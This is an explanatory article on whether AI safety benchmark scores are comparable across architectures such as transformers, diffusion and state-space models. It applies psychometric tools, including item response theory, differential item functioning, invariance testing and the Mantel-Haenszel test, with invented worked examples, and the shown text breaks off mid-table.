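# When safety test scores are comparable across different AI architectures

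## Architectures, safety tests and the problem of comparable scores

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers give an AI model to estimate how often it behaves safely. The model should refuse the prompts that ask for something dangerous and help with the ones that only sound dangerous. The result is usually a single percentage, which developers and buyers use to compare models.

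Safety test scores are easiest to compare when models generate text in the same way. Most language models write from left to right, a word or part of a word at a time, but a growing minority use other methods. A prompt meant to test safety may therefore cause problems for one design but not another, for reasons unrelated to safety. Psychometrics, the study of how tests measure people, has methods for this problem because it also arises when people with different languages or schooling take the same exam.

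Suppose a left-to-right model responds safely to 74% of a benchmark's prompts, and a diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it, responds safely to 82%. Several things could produce the gap:

- The diffusion model is more inclined to respond safely.
- Some prompts are harder for one design than for the other, even when the two systems are equally safe.
- The program that marks the responses copes badly with one model's way of writing.
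- The test mixes several behaviors, and the two models differ on only one of them, such as reproducing copyrighted text.
- A test setting, such as a limit on the length of responses, cuts off one model more often.
- Chance. On a test of 100 prompts a gap of 8 points is about 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable. On 400 prompts it is about 2.7, which is hard to put down to luck.

Educational testers face the same burden. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, writes that before testers can say one person has less science literacy than another, they must show that the test reflects science literacy rather than general intelligence or some other ability, and that the difference isn't due to randomness or an irrelevant factor. Adding more prompts deals with the randomness but doesn't rule out the other explanations, so a very long test can make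 a misleading gap look very precise.

### How each design produces an answer

"Architecture" here means the whole computation that a model runs when it answers, including any repeated passes. Two models can therefore contain the same neural network and still differ in architecture. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same broad sense.

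An **autoregressive transformer** takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities, with a "temperature" setting that controls how varied the draws are, or always takes the most probable one, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls greedy decoding. The chosen token is added to the text and the cycle repeats. The model can't change a token once it is added, so if a response starts badly, the model can only add a correction later. A tester sees the prompt and the finished text. Someone who has the model's weights can also read the probabilities at each step, but ordinary benchmark scoring doesn't use them.

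A **diffusion language model** works on many positions at once. In the common "masked" version, which *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes, every position in the response starts blank. On each pass the model predicts a token for every position, and the software fills in those where the model is most confident and leaves the rest blank for the next pass. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) presents a variant that starts from random tokens. It refines a block of 256 tokens in at most 48 passes, and about 12 on average. After each pass the software keeps the tokens the model is most certain of and replaces the others with new random ones, though a kept token can still change later. Once a block settles, it is permanent and the model starts the next one, so a long response is still generated from left to right, block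 by block.

The finished text of a diffusion model contains no record of these passes. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence while writing "Gold" wherever a number would end in 3. In some runs the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and then overwrote it, so a tester reading the output would not see that digit. A tester with access to the intermediate passes can follow much more of the computation. Engels and colleagues found that they could reduce the information passed between steps to a few candidate tokens per position without hurting performance on capability tests. The longest unreadable stretch of computation is 1.1 times as long as in Gemma 4, the left-to-right model from which Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma, if those tokens count as readable, and 28.6 times as long if they don't. Safety benchmarks that score the final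 response do not use the intermediate passes.

A **state-space model** writes from left to right like a transformer but remembers differently. A transformer's attention mechanism stores an entry for every earlier token and consults all of them at each step, so, as *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) explains, the store grows with the text. A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. For Mamba-2, a widely used design, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update as

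h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t

where x_t is the current input, h is the summary (the "state"), α_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old summary survives, and γ_t B_t sets how the new input enters. This saves memory, at some cost in ability. Lahoti and colleagues note that earlier models of this type fail at tasks as simple as telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer, and they are no longer small experiments: NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time. The output of all these models is ordinary left-to-right text. If a condition near the start of a long prompt has faded from the summary, the tester sees only a response that ignores it.

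A **reasoning model** writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This feature usually adds to another design rather than replacing it. The Nemotron 3 models that NVIDIA (2025) announced are hybrids that also reason, with a control for how much reasoning they do, and DiffusionGemma has a "thinking mode" that the user can switch on or off. On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 with thinking and 50.8 without, using the same weights. A safety score for a reasoning model likewise applies only to the setting at which the model was tested. Testers can read the working when the provider shows it, but a judge that marks only the final answer ignores it.

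### What changes along with the architecture

A model family is a named line of models, such as Qwen or Llama. One family can contain several architectures. DiffusionGemma, for example, has a different architecture from the rest of the Gemma family. Different families also often share an architecture, so comparing Qwen with Llama mostly compares their training. A typical diffusion model differs from a typical transformer in architecture, training data and safety training at once, so comparing them mixes the effects of all three.

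In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from left-to-right models called Ling and trained them further until they could fill in masked text (denoising). They then gave the models new instruction and preference training, with safety as one of its aims. If the resulting LLaDA2.0 models refused more harmful requests than a chat model built on Ling, a benchmark score could not show whether the cause was the denoising, the additional text, or the new safety training.

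DiffusionGemma allows something closer to an experiment, because the same final weights can run in either mode. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the original Gemma 4 scored 82.3. DiffusionGemma scored 79.8 when it wrote from left to right and 73.2 when it denoised. So about 2.5 points of the 9-point loss appeared with the retraining alone, and 6.6 with the change in how the model produces text. Most comparisons across architectures have no equivalent of the left-to-right score that makes this split possible. The split is rough, because Google DeepMind tuned these weights mainly for fast denoising, not for writing from left to right. GPQA also measures knowledge and reasoning, and the split might well be different for refusals.

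### Items, judges and the response matrix

Psychometricians call each question on a test an item. A safety item is a prompt or scenario and a rule for scoring the response. The rule is part of the item because the same prompt can give a different result under another rule. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

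A judge applies the rule. The judge may be a simple program that looks for particular phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose, or another language model with written instructions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used all three kinds across eight benchmarks, following the practice of each benchmark's creators, and scored every response 1 or 0. A 1 marks the response that the benchmark rewards, which is a refusal on most of the harmful-request benchmarks and an answer on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful.

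Reducing a safety score to 1 or 0 involves choices. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) studied the HarmBench results in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety scores from Stanford. Two language models had graded each response on a five-point scale, and HELM had averaged their grades. Stewart and colleagues instead counted a response as safe (1) only if both models gave it full marks. A more lenient cutoff would have changed some of their 0s to 1s.

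The scored responses form a table, the response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Here is a tiny invented one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Transformer B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Diffusion model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Diffusion model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

The two architectures have the same average score, but both transformers pass item 2 and both diffusion models fail it, including the diffusion model that does well elsewhere. With four models this could easily be an accident, but averages hide patterns like this. Real matrices are much larger. They also have more items than models, whereas in human testing thousands of people may answer a short test. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models and 398 items, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models and 5,067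 items.

### The latent trait

No one observes a model's safety directly. Testers observe responses and infer a property behind them, which psychometricians call a latent trait and write as θ (theta). For a benchmark of harmful requests, θ might stand for the model's general tendency to refuse them. Item response theory, or IRT, supplies equations that connect the trait to the ones and zeros. The two-parameter version, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, gives the probability of a safe response as

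P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The item's difficulty, b, is the level of θ at which a safe response is as likely as an unsafe one. A blunt request for a weapon would have a low b, since even weakly trained models refuse it, and the same request inside a persuasive story might have a high b. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability of a safe response rises with θ around that point. Analysts estimate a and b for every item, and θ for every model, from the response matrix. They usually fix the scale of θ so that 0 is about the average model in the pool and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.

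For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a model with θ = 1 responds safely with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.75)), or about 0.68. An average model, with θ = 0, does so with probability 0.32. If the item discriminated twice as sharply, with a = 3, the two probabilities would be 0.82 and 0.18.

The equation assumes that one number per model is enough, which is probably not true for safety as a whole. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, to describe their eight benchmarks. The meaning of θ depends on the set of items used to estimate it.

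### Impact, differential item functioning and bias

Native English speakers might score higher on a mathematics exam than students who are still learning English because the native speakers have had more years of mathematics. Psychometricians call a real difference like this impact. The exam might also include a question about the area of a "trapezoidal paddock". If the learners miss this question more often than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics, judging by the rest of the exam, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that people with the same level of the trait being measured have different chances of success depending on their group. A test without DIF has measurement invariance.

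A large gap in average scores (impact) is not evidence of DIF, and there can be a lot of DIF between groups with equal averages. Stewart and colleagues found a large gap on HarmBench, where models available only through their developers' services averaged 0.776 and models with openly available weights averaged 0.507. But once they matched models on estimated refusal ability, their test flagged no item as working differently for the two groups. When they compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's in the same way, it flagged 13 of 398 items. Both comparisons grouped models by access or developer. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published DIF analysis of a safety benchmark that groups models by architecture.

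Suppose a test item is a question about whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the model must answer yes or no before giving its reasons. The judge scores the first word. A transformer with thinking switched off has to produce that word before it has written any reasons, while a diffusion model can revise it while generating the reasons. The item then depends on a skill other than caution about chemicals, much as the paddock question depends on vocabulary.

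Google DeepMind reports an arithmetic version of this. Asked to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer first, Gemma 4 opened with −1, then worked out the correct answer, −25, and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but after five passes its opening line read −25. Google DeepMind chose this single example to show an advantage of its product, and Engels and colleagues saw DiffusionGemma lock in wrong early answers on other problems. The example shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often it would matter on a safety test.

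In the equation, the item about cleaning products might have b = 0.5 for diffusion models and b = 1.5 for transformers, with a = 1.5 for both. At the same trait level, θ = 1, the diffusion model would respond safely 68% of the time and the transformer 32%. If about 90 items in a 400-item benchmark behaved this way and the rest worked the same way for both architectures, the diffusion model would score 8 points higher without being any safer. That would account for the whole gap between 74% and 82%.

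Such an item may or may not be biased, and sources differ on whether DIF implies a cause. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) includes the cause in its description of DIF, as "group-specific bias or ambiguity" in the item. Stewart and colleagues treat DIF as a statistical difference that remains after matching, and say that a flag does not establish why the difference occurs. Their usage is safer because the response matrix contains no information about what an item ought to measure, which requires a separate argument.

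Whether the same data show bias depends on what the test is meant to measure. Vocabulary is a nuisance in a test of pure mathematics, but it may be a fair part of a test for nurses who must read dosage instructions. If the cleaning-products item is meant to measure a general tendency to avoid harm, its dependence on answering first makes it unfair to transformers. But if the developer plans to use the model in a product that shows users only the first word, the transformer's failures are real safety failures, and removing the item would conceal them. HarmBench's copyright items raise the same problem. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, and much less on whether it judges the request harmful. A group of models with different training data could therefore show DIF on those items, which would count as bias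 in a measure of refusal but as a legitimate finding in a measure of legal exposure.

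## What invariance requires and what response data cannot settle

One equation defines measurement invariance, the absence of DIF:

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

Here X is the response to an item or set of items, and θ is the trait. If we know a model's θ, learning that it is a diffusion model should not change our prediction of how it will respond. Gideon Mellenbergh, a Dutch psychometrician, defined an unbiased item this way in 1989. William Meredith's 1993 version is stricter because it requires the equation to hold however the groups are selected from a larger population.

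A test of the equation covers only the groupings researchers try, so Stewart and colleagues' HarmBench results for access and developer don't show whether the equation holds across architectures.

### Four levels of invariance

No one can observe θ, so testing the equation takes a model of how θ produces responses. The usual choice is the factor model, which suits responses scored on a scale, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 10:

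x = ν + λθ + ε

The intercept ν is the expected rating of a system with θ = 0. The loading λ is how much the rating rises for each unit of θ, and ε is whatever else affects the response, including chance.

Suppose an item has ν = 5 and λ = 2 for transformers, so the expected rating for a transformer with θ = 1 is 7. If diffusion models have the same λ but ν = 4, the expected rating for a diffusion model with θ = 1 is 6, and diffusion models score one point lower on average than transformers at every level of safety. With unequal loadings, the size and direction of the gap can depend on θ. If diffusion models have ν = 5 but λ = 1, their expected rating is again 6 at θ = 1, but at θ = −1 it is 4, compared with 3 for transformers. The item then makes safe diffusion models look less safe than equally safe transformers, and unsafe ones look safer.

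Researchers usually test for invariance in steps. At each step, they force more parameters to be equal across groups and fit the model again. The models are nested. Each is a restricted version of the one before, so it cannot fit the data better, and researchers judge the restriction by how much worse the fit becomes. With a large sample, a significance test will reject invariance even when the departures from it are trivial, so most researchers also look at the drop in an index of fit. A common one is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that fits no better than one that treats the items as unrelated.

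Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, ran these steps on a survey in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions rated scientists on 12 items covering competence, integrity, benevolence and openness.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it allows | CFI in the trust survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which traits | Saying that the test has the same structure | 0.956 |
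| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | Comparing how the trait relates to other variables | 0.950 |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, ν | Comparing group averages | 0.921 |
| Strict | Also the variance of ε | Comparing average scores on yes/no items | 0.870 |

Yang and Ma used conventional cutoffs, accepting a drop in CFI of less than 0.02 at the metric step and less than 0.01 at later steps. CFI fell by 0.006 at the metric step, which passed. It fell by 0.029 at the scalar step, which failed, though two other measures of fit stayed within their limits. By the usual rules, researchers could therefore compare how strongly trust in scientists is related to education in each country, but not whether Danes trust scientists more than Greeks do.

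Safety benchmarks mostly score responses 1 or 0, so strict invariance matters more for them than for ratings. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) showed that with two-category items, scalar invariance isn't enough even to compare group averages on the trait, because a 1 or 0 records only which side of a threshold the response fell on. Suppose a response counts as safe whenever θ + ε is above −1. A system with θ = 0 then responds safely 84% of the time if ε has a standard deviation of 1, but only 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 2. On a hard item, with the threshold at +1, the same change raises the rate from 16% to 31%. So a group of models whose behavior varies more from prompt to prompt would look less safe on easy items and safer on hard ones, even with the same average tendency. In simulations, Tse and colleagues found that ignoring such differences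 could raise the rate of false findings to as much as 19.52%, when researchers normally aim for 5%.

In the two-parameter model, the discrimination, a, depends on both the loading and the noise, and the difficulty, b, depends on the threshold. For yes/no items, the four levels therefore reduce to one requirement, that each item has the same a and b in every group.

### A bias that every item shares

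Estimating a and b separately for each group and comparing the results isn't enough to check that requirement, because θ has no natural zero, so the two sets of estimates aren't on the same scale.

The simplest example uses the Rasch model, which is the two-parameter model with a = 1 for every item, so the probability of a safe response depends only on θ − b. Suppose an analyst fits it separately to transformers and diffusion models, setting the average θ of each group to 0. The analyst gets difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for three items with transformers, and 0, 1 and 2 for the same items with diffusion models. Every item may be one unit harder for diffusion models, or the items may be equally difficult for both groups and the diffusion models one unit less safe on average.

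| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally safe, harder items: θ − b | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Less safe, same items: θ − b | −1 − (−1) = 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Chance of a safe response, either way | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The table is for an average diffusion model, but the same cancellation happens for all the others. The two explanations therefore agree on the probability of every possible row of ones and zeros. They fit any data equally well, so testing more diffusion models would not help tell them apart.

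Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) state the general rule in *A Different View on DIF* that an analyst can add any constant to all the item difficulties in one group, and the same constant to that group's trait levels, without changing the model. Bechger and Maris (2014) conclude in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* that responses determine how much more difficult one item is than another, but not how difficult either item is. They therefore define DIF for pairs of items instead of single items.

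The test responses alone therefore can't reveal a bias shared by all the items. Many possible problems in comparing architectures are of this kind. A judge might read one architecture's style as slightly less of a refusal, whatever the topic, or a badly chosen prompt format might make every diffusion model a little more compliant. If the effect is about the same size on every item, a DIF analysis will flag nothing and the whole effect will appear as a lower θ. In the invented benchmark where diffusion models led by 82% to 74%, about 90 of the 400 items caused the gap, and an analyst might be able to find them. A smaller shift on all 400 could produce the same 8-point gap without making any item stand out. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a 2023 comment by the psychometrician Alexander Robitzsch, gives this as the reason that passing an invariance test isn't enough for valid measurement.

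Uneven shifts do leave a trace. Let the diffusion models' difficulties come out as −1, 0 and 2 instead. Items 1 and 2 are one unit apart for both architectures. But item 3 is one unit above item 2 for transformers and two units above it for diffusion models, so item 3 has moved relative to the others. The responses establish that much and no more. How safe the diffusion models are still depends on an assumption:

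| Assumption | What follows for the items | Average θ of diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 work alike for both | Item 3 is 1 unit harder for diffusion models | 0, the same as transformers |
| Item 3 works alike for both | Items 1 and 2 are 1 unit easier for diffusion models | −1 |
| The differences average out to zero | Items 1 and 2 are ⅓ easier, item 3 is ⅔ harder | −⅓ |

All the rows fit equally well. Most people would pick the top one because it has DIF in one item instead of two. Bechger and colleagues point out that this choice relies on a rule about how common DIF is, which does not come from the data, and they ask analysts who use such a rule to state it. Under this rule, an item that shows DIF in one test may appear free of it in another test where most items are like it.

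The choice of which items to treat as working the same way for both groups can matter a lot in practice. Bechger and colleagues invented an arithmetic test for primary and secondary school pupils with three items: a subtraction (365 − 277), a sum that requires knowing the order of operations, and a problem with fractions. The difficulty of the subtraction relative to the other two items differs between the groups. If the analyst assumes that the other two items work the same way for both groups, half of the second group reaches the pass mark. If the analyst instead assumes this about the subtraction, as an expert on the curriculum might, about 10% do, even though the pupils' answers are the same. A developer that requires a minimum safety score before releasing a model could face the same problem.

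Items that look identical can still work differently in two groups. Bechger and colleagues also analyzed a 15-item part of an IQ test taken by two samples of 12-year-olds (424 and 572 children), one on a computer and the other on paper. The questions looked identical on screen and on paper, and the Rasch model fitted each sample, but the items' relative difficulties differed between the samples (p < 0.0001). The items fell into roughly three clusters, of seven, five and three, and relative difficulties within each cluster stayed mostly the same. An analyst could use any of the clusters as the fixed point for comparison, and each would give a different estimate of the gap between the groups. Since these were separate samples, differences between the children may have contributed, but Bechger and colleagues think the presentation had an effect. Switching from paper to computer is a smaller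 change than switching from left-to-right writing to denoising.

### DIF as a second trait

An item can move relative to the others because it measures something besides θ. Robin Shealy and William Stout worked out this explanation formally in 1993. Call the second trait η (eta), and suppose that the log odds of a safe response, meaning the logarithm of the chance of a safe response divided by the chance of an unsafe one, are

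a(θ − b) + cη

where c is the item's sensitivity to η. DIF then needs two ingredients. The item must be sensitive to η, and the groups must differ in η among systems with the same θ. A mathematics question full of hard vocabulary shows no DIF between two groups who read equally well.

The item about mixing cleaning products, where the judge scores only the first word, fits this pattern. Here η would be the ability to get the answer right before writing out the reasons. Let a, b and c all be 1.5, and suppose η is 0 for every transformer and 1 for every diffusion model. The item then has its ordinary difficulty of 1.5 for transformers. Diffusion models gain 1.5 in log odds, which is equivalent to lowering the difficulty to 0.5. An analyst who leaves η out of the model would find that the same item has a different difficulty for each architecture.

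This also explains why items cluster. Items that don't depend on η stay together, and items that depend on it to a similar degree move together. If every item depended on η equally, there would be only one cluster, and a difference in η would look like a difference in θ.

Bechger and colleagues add that the second trait can be undetectable within each group. Suppose that among transformers, skill at answering first rises in exact proportion to caution, and that the same is true among diffusion models, except that they are all one unit better at it than equally cautious transformers. A one-trait statistical model then fits each architecture perfectly, and the second trait appears only when the two are compared. So evidence that a benchmark measures a single trait among transformers, the kind of evidence most benchmarks could have, doesn't show that it measures a single trait across architectures.

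If DIF comes from a second trait, Bechger and colleagues suggest an alternative to deleting the affected items, which is to keep the clusters and report the difference between the groups on each one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' three safety traits could be reported this way. Suppose diffusion models refused harmful requests as strictly as transformers but were less truthful. A single θ for all eight benchmarks would produce DIF on the truthfulness items, and someone might remove them as faulty. Separate scores would show a difference in truthfulness. Someone would still have to read the items to decide what each cluster measures.

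### Does a fair comparison require invariance?

Full invariance is rare, so it matters whether researchers need it. The traditional view, which owes most to Meredith and Roger Millsap, is that researchers can treat a difference in scores as a difference in the trait only if the test is invariant. Without invariance, an 8-point gap between systems comes partly from the trait and partly from how the test works on each system, and the responses don't determine how much comes from each.

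Robitzsch rejects this, arguing that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. He sees no reason why six items about self-concept should have to work the same way for men and women, and he considers uneven items a normal feature of measurement. Similarly, the average effect of a drug in a trial is well defined even if the drug helps some patients more than others, and no one throws out the patients who responded unusually. By the same reasoning, the items on which diffusion models do unusually badly would be part of the result, and removing them would create a different benchmark.

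How much this matters depends on why the test's items were chosen. If a hospital writes 200 prompts to match what its patients ask, the average score is meaningful to the hospital even if every item works differently for different architectures. Many benchmarks have no such justification for their mix of items. Doubling the number of copyright prompts would change the score gap between two architectures, and there may be no reason to prefer either version of the test.

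Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of the non-invariance in cross-country surveys of values is a by-product of scales with a top and a bottom. If a country averages 9.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, its people cannot differ much in their answers. This weakens the correlations between items, so the loadings differ from those in other countries even if everyone understood the questions perfectly. The invariance test would then fail because of the difference in averages that the researcher wanted to measure.

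Safety scores are often near the top of their scale too. An item that half the models pass has a variance of 0.25, while one that 95% pass has a variance of 0.0475. The objection therefore applies to ordinary factor analysis of pass rates. It applies less to the two-parameter model, whose curve flattens near 0% and 100% by design, though items that nearly every model passes still provide little information about θ.

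Welzel and colleagues would judge a measure by its links to other variables. In their view, a measure works if countries' scores correlate with their institutions or wealth as theory predicts, whatever the invariance test finds. Two groups of critics replied. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that researchers can apply single tools too narrowly, but use simulations and World Values Survey data to argue that scores can have all the expected links and still be biased. For example, if every diffusion model's safety score were raised by 10 points, the correlations between safety scores and other variables within each architecture would stay the same, but every comparison between diffusion models and another architecture would be off by 10 points.

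Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues made the other reply, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). They argue that checking a score against outside variables already assumes that the score is comparable across groups, so it can't replace a test of comparability. They also find too little theory behind Welzel and colleagues' premise that values are "formative". In a formative measure the items make up the thing measured, as the prices in a basket of goods make up a price index, whereas in a "reflective" measure an underlying trait causes the responses.

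For safety benchmarks I would expect this to be the real crux.

If a general tendency to avoid harm causes a model's refusals, then invariance matters, because the items are only evidence of that tendency. If the score is just an index of how many listed harms a model would commit, there is no underlying tendency θ, and the definition of invariance does not apply. But such an index covers only the listed prompts, so anyone who uses it to predict behavior on other prompts is again assuming an underlying tendency.

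Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered both replies in *Against the Mainstream*. They offer a mathematical proof, with an empirical illustration, that differences between group averages on closed-ended scales are enough to produce non-invariance. That is a good reason not to treat a failed invariance test as proof that people understood the items differently. The proof does not address a bias shared by all the items, which the test would not detect.

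In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt calls invariance valuable but not strictly necessary. Using answers about social and political trust from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries, he found that simple country averages were practically the same as scores from a factor model that tolerates small departures from invariance. This is reassuring for anyone who finds averages easier to explain, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by every item, because both kinds of score come from the same answers and would both be affected.

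The survey on trust in scientists shows how hard it can be to tell what a correction has done. After the scalar step failed, Yang and Ma tried letting some items differ between countries, but the model did not converge. They then used alignment, which searches for the country averages that leave the smallest differences between items. Alignment also involves a choice like the one in the three-item example. Yang and Ma used a setting that spreads the differences over many items, whereas the software's default tends to assign them to a few. In their main analysis, only benevolence and openness gave a usable solution, so they dropped the six items on competence and integrity. In five other versions of the analysis, competence also gave a usable solution.

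With the aligned scores, 62 of the 68 countries changed rank, by a median of three places. Most of this change came from dropping half the test rather than from the alignment. When Yang and Ma ranked the countries on the six remaining items without aligning them, 62 countries again moved, by the same median. Aligning the six-item score moved only 36 countries, by a median of one place. The pattern was similar for the original survey's finding that people with populist attitudes toward science trust scientists less. It disappeared with the aligned scores, but the regression results for the aligned and unaligned six-item scores did not differ significantly. A safety researcher who deletes flagged items could likewise change a ranking more than the DIF had.

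### When the aim is to predict harm

Many people who read a safety score care about θ only as a guide to what a model will do once it is in use. For them, the side that insists on invariance recommends putting θ on a common scale first and predicting harm from that. The critics would go straight to outcomes and ask whether models with higher scores cause less harm, and whether the relationship is the same for each architecture. A simple version is

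expected harm = α + β × score

with α and β estimated separately for transformers and diffusion models. If the estimates agree, a buyer can use the score for both, even if some items show DIF.

Correcting for DIF can improve predictions too. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) examines four child-rearing questions that American political scientists use to measure authoritarianism. Black Americans score higher on this measure than White Americans, yet express more egalitarian views on policy. One possible reason is that people may value respect for elders because of family norms rather than a liking for hierarchy. Zheng held item parameters equal across groups for the questions that seemed to work alike in both, and let the others differ. This narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it, and the link between authoritarianism and policy attitudes became stronger. With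 only four questions, the result depends heavily on which ones Zheng held equal.

Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that even under scalar invariance, two people from different groups with the same score may not have the same expected trait level. For their expected levels to match, the groups must also have equal averages and the test must be equally reliable in both. Every score contains some luck, and a score far above a group's average probably contains more good luck than one close to it. Suppose half the variation in scores on a short test reflects the trait and the rest is noise. Two models score 80, one from an architecture that averages 80 and the other from one that averages 70. The best estimate for the first model is 80, and for the second it is 75, halfway back to its group's average. On a test where 90% of the variation reflects the trait, the second estimate would be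 79. So a buyer who compares two models on a short test could underestimate the harm from one of them, even if every item is free of DIF.

Comparing outcomes directly works only if the outcomes are measured correctly. If a company finds harmful conversations with the same judge that scored the benchmark, and that judge misclassifies diffusion models' refusals, the benchmark and the incident records will agree but both will be wrong. Meuleman and colleagues' point about outside variables applies here too. The systems may also be used for different work. A fast diffusion model that mostly edits code gets fewer dangerous requests than a transformer that answers medical questions, so a lower incident rate wouldn't show that it is safer.

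With a new architecture, there are no incident records at all when someone has to decide whether to release it. The developer can only take the relationship between scores and harm from older, mostly left-to-right models and apply it to the new one. That assumes

P(harm | score, architecture) = P(harm | score)

which has the same form as the definition of invariance, with harm in place of the response and the score in place of the trait. The benchmark's response matrix contains no information about harm in use, so even a perfect set of DIF results could not show that the assumption is true.

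## How DIF tests work, with a safety item worked through

To test an item for DIF, an analyst takes models from two groups that look about equally safe on the rest of the benchmark and checks whether they do equally well on that item. The steps are:

1. Define the groups. The reference group is the baseline, and the focal group is usually the one that the analyst suspects is at a disadvantage.
2. Choose a matching score, such as the number of safe responses each model gave.
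3. Choose anchor items, which the analyst assumes work the same way in both groups, and base the matching score on them.
4. Test each item by comparing models from the two groups that have similar matching scores.
5. Take the items that show DIF out of the anchors, recompute the matching scores and test every item again, until the list of flagged items stops changing.
6. Correct for having run a large number of tests.
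7. Check how large each remaining difference is.
8. Read the flagged items, and the responses to them, to work out what could have caused the difference.

Most of the trouble starts with the anchors, because the response matrix alone can't settle which items work alike.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Suppose one benchmark item asks the model to complete a phishing email with the key phrases left blank. The safe response is to decline. Diffusion models might do worse on this item than equally safe transformers, because many of them learned to write by filling in blanks. An analyst has results for 240 models and sorts them into three strata by their scores on the anchor items. Transformers are the reference group and diffusion models are the focal group. All the numbers are invented.

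| Score on the anchors | Transformers: safe / unsafe | Diffusion models: safe / unsafe | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 3 |
| Middle | 30 / 10 | 20 / 20 | 3 |
| High | 36 / 4 | 30 / 10 | 3 |

In the low stratum, the transformers' odds of a safe response are 20 to 20, or 1. The diffusion models' odds are 10 to 30, or ⅓, so the odds ratio is 3. It is also 3 in the other two strata.

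The Mantel-Haenszel test, which Mantel and Haenszel introduced in biostatistics in 1959, combines the strata into a single odds ratio. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is

α = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T)

In each stratum, A and B are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses from the reference group, C and D are the same for the focal group, and T is the total number of models. For the phishing item,

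α = (600/80 + 600/80 + 360/80) / (200/80 + 200/80 + 120/80) = 19.5 / 6.5 = 3

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American exam developer, converts α to an index, Δ = −2.35 ln α. Here Δ is −2.35 × 1.099, or −2.58. A Δ of 0 means no DIF, and a negative Δ means the focal group does worse on the item than matched members of the reference group. By the usual convention, DIF is large if Δ is above 1.5 or below −1.5.

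To see whether chance could explain the result, the analyst works out how many safe responses the transformers would give if the item had no DIF. Half the models in each stratum are transformers, so they should give half the safe responses: 15 of 30, 25 of 50 and 33 of 66, or 73 in all. They actually gave 86. The variance of that count, if there is no DIF, is 12.42, and the test statistic is

χ² = (|86 − 73| − 0.5)² / 12.42 = 12.58

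A value this high would come up by chance about 4 times in 10,000. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence, since even with 240 models the 95% confidence interval for Δ runs from about −4.0 to −1.2.

Transformers passed the phishing item 72% of the time and diffusion models 50%, but that gap would not have been enough to show DIF, because a similar gap can come from impact alone. For example, both architectures might pass another invented item 25%, 50% and 75% of the time in the low, middle and high strata. If those strata contain 20, 40 and 60 transformers and 60, 40 and 20 diffusion models, the transformers pass 58% of the time overall and the diffusion models 42%. The item has no DIF, because the odds ratio is 1 in every stratum.

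### Choosing the anchors

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, illustrate the effect of a bad anchor with five items that follow the Rasch model. Three work the same way in both groups, and the other two are easier for the focal group, by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. The analyst unluckily chooses the item with the 0.8 difference as the only anchor.

| Advantage to the focal group | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Error in the focal group's average θ |
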